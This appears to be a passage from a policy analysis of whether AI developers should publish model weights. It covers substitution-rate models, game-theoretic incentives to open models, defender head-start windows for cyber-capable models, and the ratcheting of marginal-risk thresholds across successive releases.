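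Withholding a model delays a group only until it finds an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group does so at a constant rate λ, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt). Publishing the model would have given the group the capability immediately, so

capability that release adds after t years = usefulness × e^(−λt)

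In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, which means an average of 17 months. These values are illustrative, not measured. Opportunists have few other routes, so their λ is close to zero. If the model's usefulness is set at 1 for every group, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries after one year, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunists.

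On these numbers, withholding a model holds back opportunists most, followed by defenders and then the adversaries it is mainly meant to stop. The order of defenders and adversaries can reverse when the model is more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more for adversaries (0.68 against 0.61) because the model is five times as useful for attack.

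### Adding a rival's open release

When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, Commey adds up their rates. His baseline already includes rivals' releases in general. To illustrate the effect of one more release, suppose that another company is likely to publish a comparable model, at a rate of 1 per year, and that everyone could use it as soon as it came out. This rate is not one of Commey's estimates.

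| Group | λ before | Release adds after one year | λ with the rival | Release adds after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.14 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Opportunists | near 0 | nearly 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The rival's open release cuts every figure by the same 63%. Opportunists had the most to gain from a release, so holding back did the most to limit them, and its effect on them falls the most in absolute terms. Theft would not cause this drop, because a state agency that steals weights has no reason to share them with petty criminals, whereas an open release reaches them too.

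How much a rival's release undermines restraint depends on how easily opportunists can use the rival's model. If the model's size and cost kept the rate at which they gain the capability at 0.2 instead of 1, withholding would still keep 82% of the capability from them after a year. A huge model like K3 therefore undermines restraint less than an equally capable small one would.

In the table, the rival's model also weakens the case for publishing. When a developer withholds its model, defenders lose 0.50 without the rival but only 0.18 with it, because they can use the rival's model too. A developer that says its model adds no danger because a full substitute exists can't also say that defenders badly need it. The remaining reasons to publish are mostly commercial or national influence, or some advantage that the rival's model lacks, such as a supplier that defenders trust.

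### When restriction still wins

Commey judges each policy by its total effect on society. He adds up the yearly benefits minus the yearly harms, counts later years for less, and subtracts a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. In a simplified version of the model, open release beats controlled access once sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

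Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year, and θ is a ratio. Its numerator is how much better controlled access would be than release if these adversaries never found a substitute, and its denominator is the extra harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 substitutes a year, or about one every three years. If θ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05, or about one a year. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss is severe, no rate is fast enough to make release the better choice.

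The full model has more inputs, including how well safeguards deter casual misuse and how much they hinder legitimate work. Commey calculated the best policy at the baseline values and at 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
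| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Minimal restrictions work best when there is very little misuse to deter, and safeguarded open weights work best when misuse is moderate. The window tends to work best when misuse is higher, and controlled access when it is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Default safeguards can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they still stop some casual users.

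The shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access won in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed those ranges, and in 32.3% when he widened them. Comparisons within the results are more informative. The share for controlled access fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution rates to 12.9% in the fastest. It rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. In this model, the number of casual attackers matters more than what China or organised criminals could get anyway, which is often the focus of the debate about publishing.

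The full calculation assumes that publishing adds a fixed amount of harm from opportunistic misuse, so it doesn't account for the decline shown in the earlier table. Anyone using it after a rival's release would have to lower that input manually. Commey does recommend a new review when new foreign weights are released.

Several other assumptions limit the results:

- The chance of finding a substitute never changes, although in practice it jumps when a strong model comes out.
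- Each group finds its substitute independently, whereas a rival's release reaches them all on the same day. The figures in the table above survive this because each concerns a single group, but calculations about which group gets there first may not.
- A substitute is either adequate or useless, with nothing in between.
- In the baseline, everyone can use published weights immediately.

### Whether a rival's release makes opening pay

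A developer's interests may differ from society's. Commey notes that a hosted service earns subscription revenue whether or not restriction makes anyone safer, so a company can have an incentive to withhold too much. It can also have an incentive to publish too much, if a release undercuts a competitor and other people are harmed by misuse.

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the developers' side as a game. The players are companies or countries in a race to build the best AI. Each starts from some level of scientific progress and decides whether to open its model. Opening helps the developer itself, because outsiders fix faults and good researchers want to join, but it also helps each rival by some amount. The final scores are

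position = starting point + own gain from opening + gains from rivals that open

payoff = own position − position of the best rival

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. Opening is part of such an equilibrium if every player that opens gains at least as much from opening as this adds to its best rival's position.

This explains why developers that are behind tend to open. Suppose one developer is at 100 and another at 70. If the weaker one opens, it gains 3 and the leader, which has little to learn from it, gains 1. The gap shrinks from 30 to 28, so the weaker developer benefits from opening. If the leader opens, it also gains 3, but the weaker developer gains 10. The leader stays closed because opening would cut its lead to 23. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches American practice in 2026, when the developers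 that published their best models had no stronger closed model to protect.

In the two-player version of the game, neither player's choice depends on what the other does. The leader loses 7 points of its lead by opening, whether or not its rival has opened. A rival's release therefore creates no pressure to follow, even if it helps the rival catch up.

With more players, a rival's release can change the order of the competitors and even discourage a developer from opening its own model. For example, opening might add 3 points to the developer's score, 1 to the leader's 100 and 8 to a middle player's 90. The best rival's score would rise by only 1, to 101, so the developer should open. But if the middle player has already opened its own model and climbed to 96, the developer's opening would lift that player to 104. The best rival's score would then rise by 4, more than the developer's 3, so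 the developer should stay closed.

Mladenovic and colleagues also show that if developers can open their models partially, for example by publishing weights but not data, there is always at least one equilibrium in which no developer chooses at random. If they can only open fully or not at all, checking whether anyone opens in some equilibrium is computationally hard in general, though standard software can handle small cases.

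The game's payoffs include scientific progress but not revenue or harm from misuse. The game may therefore help explain why a developer would open its model, but a developer with the same payoffs would make the same choice however much harm its model could do.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of a single firm's choice, shows the pressure to follow more directly. In the model, a firm gains more from staying closed when its quality lead over the available open models is larger. A strong release by a rival shrinks that lead and so makes opening more attractive. Meta's reversal is consistent with this, since Kimi K3 came out between the closed Muse Spark and the open version, though Meta also had other reasons.

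If all developers published everything they learned, the race might slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses laboratories competing for a prize, such as being first to build a very powerful system. Once they share all their findings, each laboratory's work brings every laboratory closer to the goal at the same speed, so no one can pull ahead, each of N laboratories wins with probability 1/N, and the incentive to rush disappears. But this result assumes that everyone shares findings at once, which goes far beyond publishing weights. American and Chinese companies can publish some models and keep their best work secret.

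### How long a head start can last

A developer can also delay a release instead of refusing it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long defenders should have a model that can find and exploit software flaws before attackers get it. In their setup, the laboratory chooses how long a head start to give, and a defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same flaws.

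The defender has more to do than the attacker, because it must find the flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from a patch once the defender has shipped one. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a certain probability, so the average number of weeks for a series of steps is the sum of 1/probability across the steps.

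Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results while playing five security experts. In these estimates, an attacker using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 31% of the time at finding a flaw and 26% of the time at writing an exploit, which takes 7.1 weeks on average. A defender using the same model needs about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch, and users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, writing an exploit takes 11.7 weeks, so on average the defender ships a patch slightly before the exploit is ready.

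Giving both sides better models therefore does little for defenders. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per week, while defenders' losses barely changed. Giving defenders a head start helped much more. When the model improved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and defenders had two flaws to fix, the best head start was 24 weeks. It cut attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week and worked better than either releasing the model publicly at once or withholding it from everyone.

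The exact length of the head start deserves little weight, because it depends on an assumed cost of delay and falls to 12 weeks with a single flaw. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, holding in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the estimated probabilities.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories for future work, but it could cut the head start short. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in week 10, attackers can use that one, and the remaining 14 weeks cost the laboratory revenue without giving defenders an advantage. At Commey's baseline rate, there is a 65% chance that sophisticated adversaries find no substitute within 168 days. With the additional rival from the earlier example, the chance falls to 41%. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, so a laboratory at the frontier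 could have expected a head start of about 24 weeks to work, but not a much longer one.

Commey adds that a window protects no one unless defenders use it. He calculates

chance of a useful head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute and τ is the length of the window in years. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), a one-year window has only an 11% chance of success, and extending it forever would barely help. With his baseline values the chance is 70%, and adding the rival lowers it to 56%. A laboratory facing fast rivals can do more by helping defenders deploy patches quickly than by lengthening the window.

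### The ratchet

The arguments so far concern one release at a time, but Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time with 2023 technology, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may raise the success rate by at most 3 percentage points above the rate with the best public model.

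| Release | Novices' success rate | Added over the best public model | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| B | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| C | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| D | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| E | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five developers follow the rule, but novices end up succeeding four times as often. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases this way "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The rule also weakens the incentive to be careful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

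A developer that only matches the best public model does not advance the ratchet. But tests are imprecise, and a developer that can measure success only to within 3 points may believe it has matched a rival's model when it has exceeded it. Williams and colleagues also expect competitive pressure to bias developers towards concluding that their models only match what is already public.

It also matters which public models a new release is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive review for open models that exceed the best closed ones. An open model just below that level could still be far more useful to attackers than any earlier open model. Comparing it with a monitored closed model would understate the increase, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards and use it without being monitored.

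One response to the ratchet is to set fixed thresholds. Under a 15% limit on novices' success, release D would be unacceptable no matter what others had published. Other industries use fixed limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the aviation standard that a catastrophic failure should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The outcomes AI developers fear are rare and hard to estimate, so developers have no comparable figures and base their thresholds on capabilities instead. OpenAI's High threshold is fixed in this sense, but the company's clause on rivals allows it to relax the safeguards tied to that threshold.

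Another reply is to freeze the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline with only 2023 technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are often unclear about which they use. With a frozen baseline, every safety report would include the last column of the table, and a limit of 10 points would stop release D. The developer can still report the comparison with already available models, which it needs to know what its own release would change.

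Neither reply stops a rival from releasing a model. If one company withholds D and another publishes it, novices reach 17% anyway, and the first company faces the substitution argument again, this time with a stronger model already public. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that after OpenAI tested gpt-oss and published it, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A frozen baseline would have shown the accumulated risk, but only a rule covering all of these companies could have limited it.

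Supporters of open release can argue that the table leaves out defenders' gains. If each new model also helps defenders, attackers' real success rate may rise more slowly than the tests suggest, or fall. This is most plausible for software, where a patch can remove a flaw permanently. But even there, the results of Landolt and colleagues suggest that when both sides improve together, defenders stay about as effective while attacks become more frequent. In biology, as Amodei argued, defenders' gains could take years.
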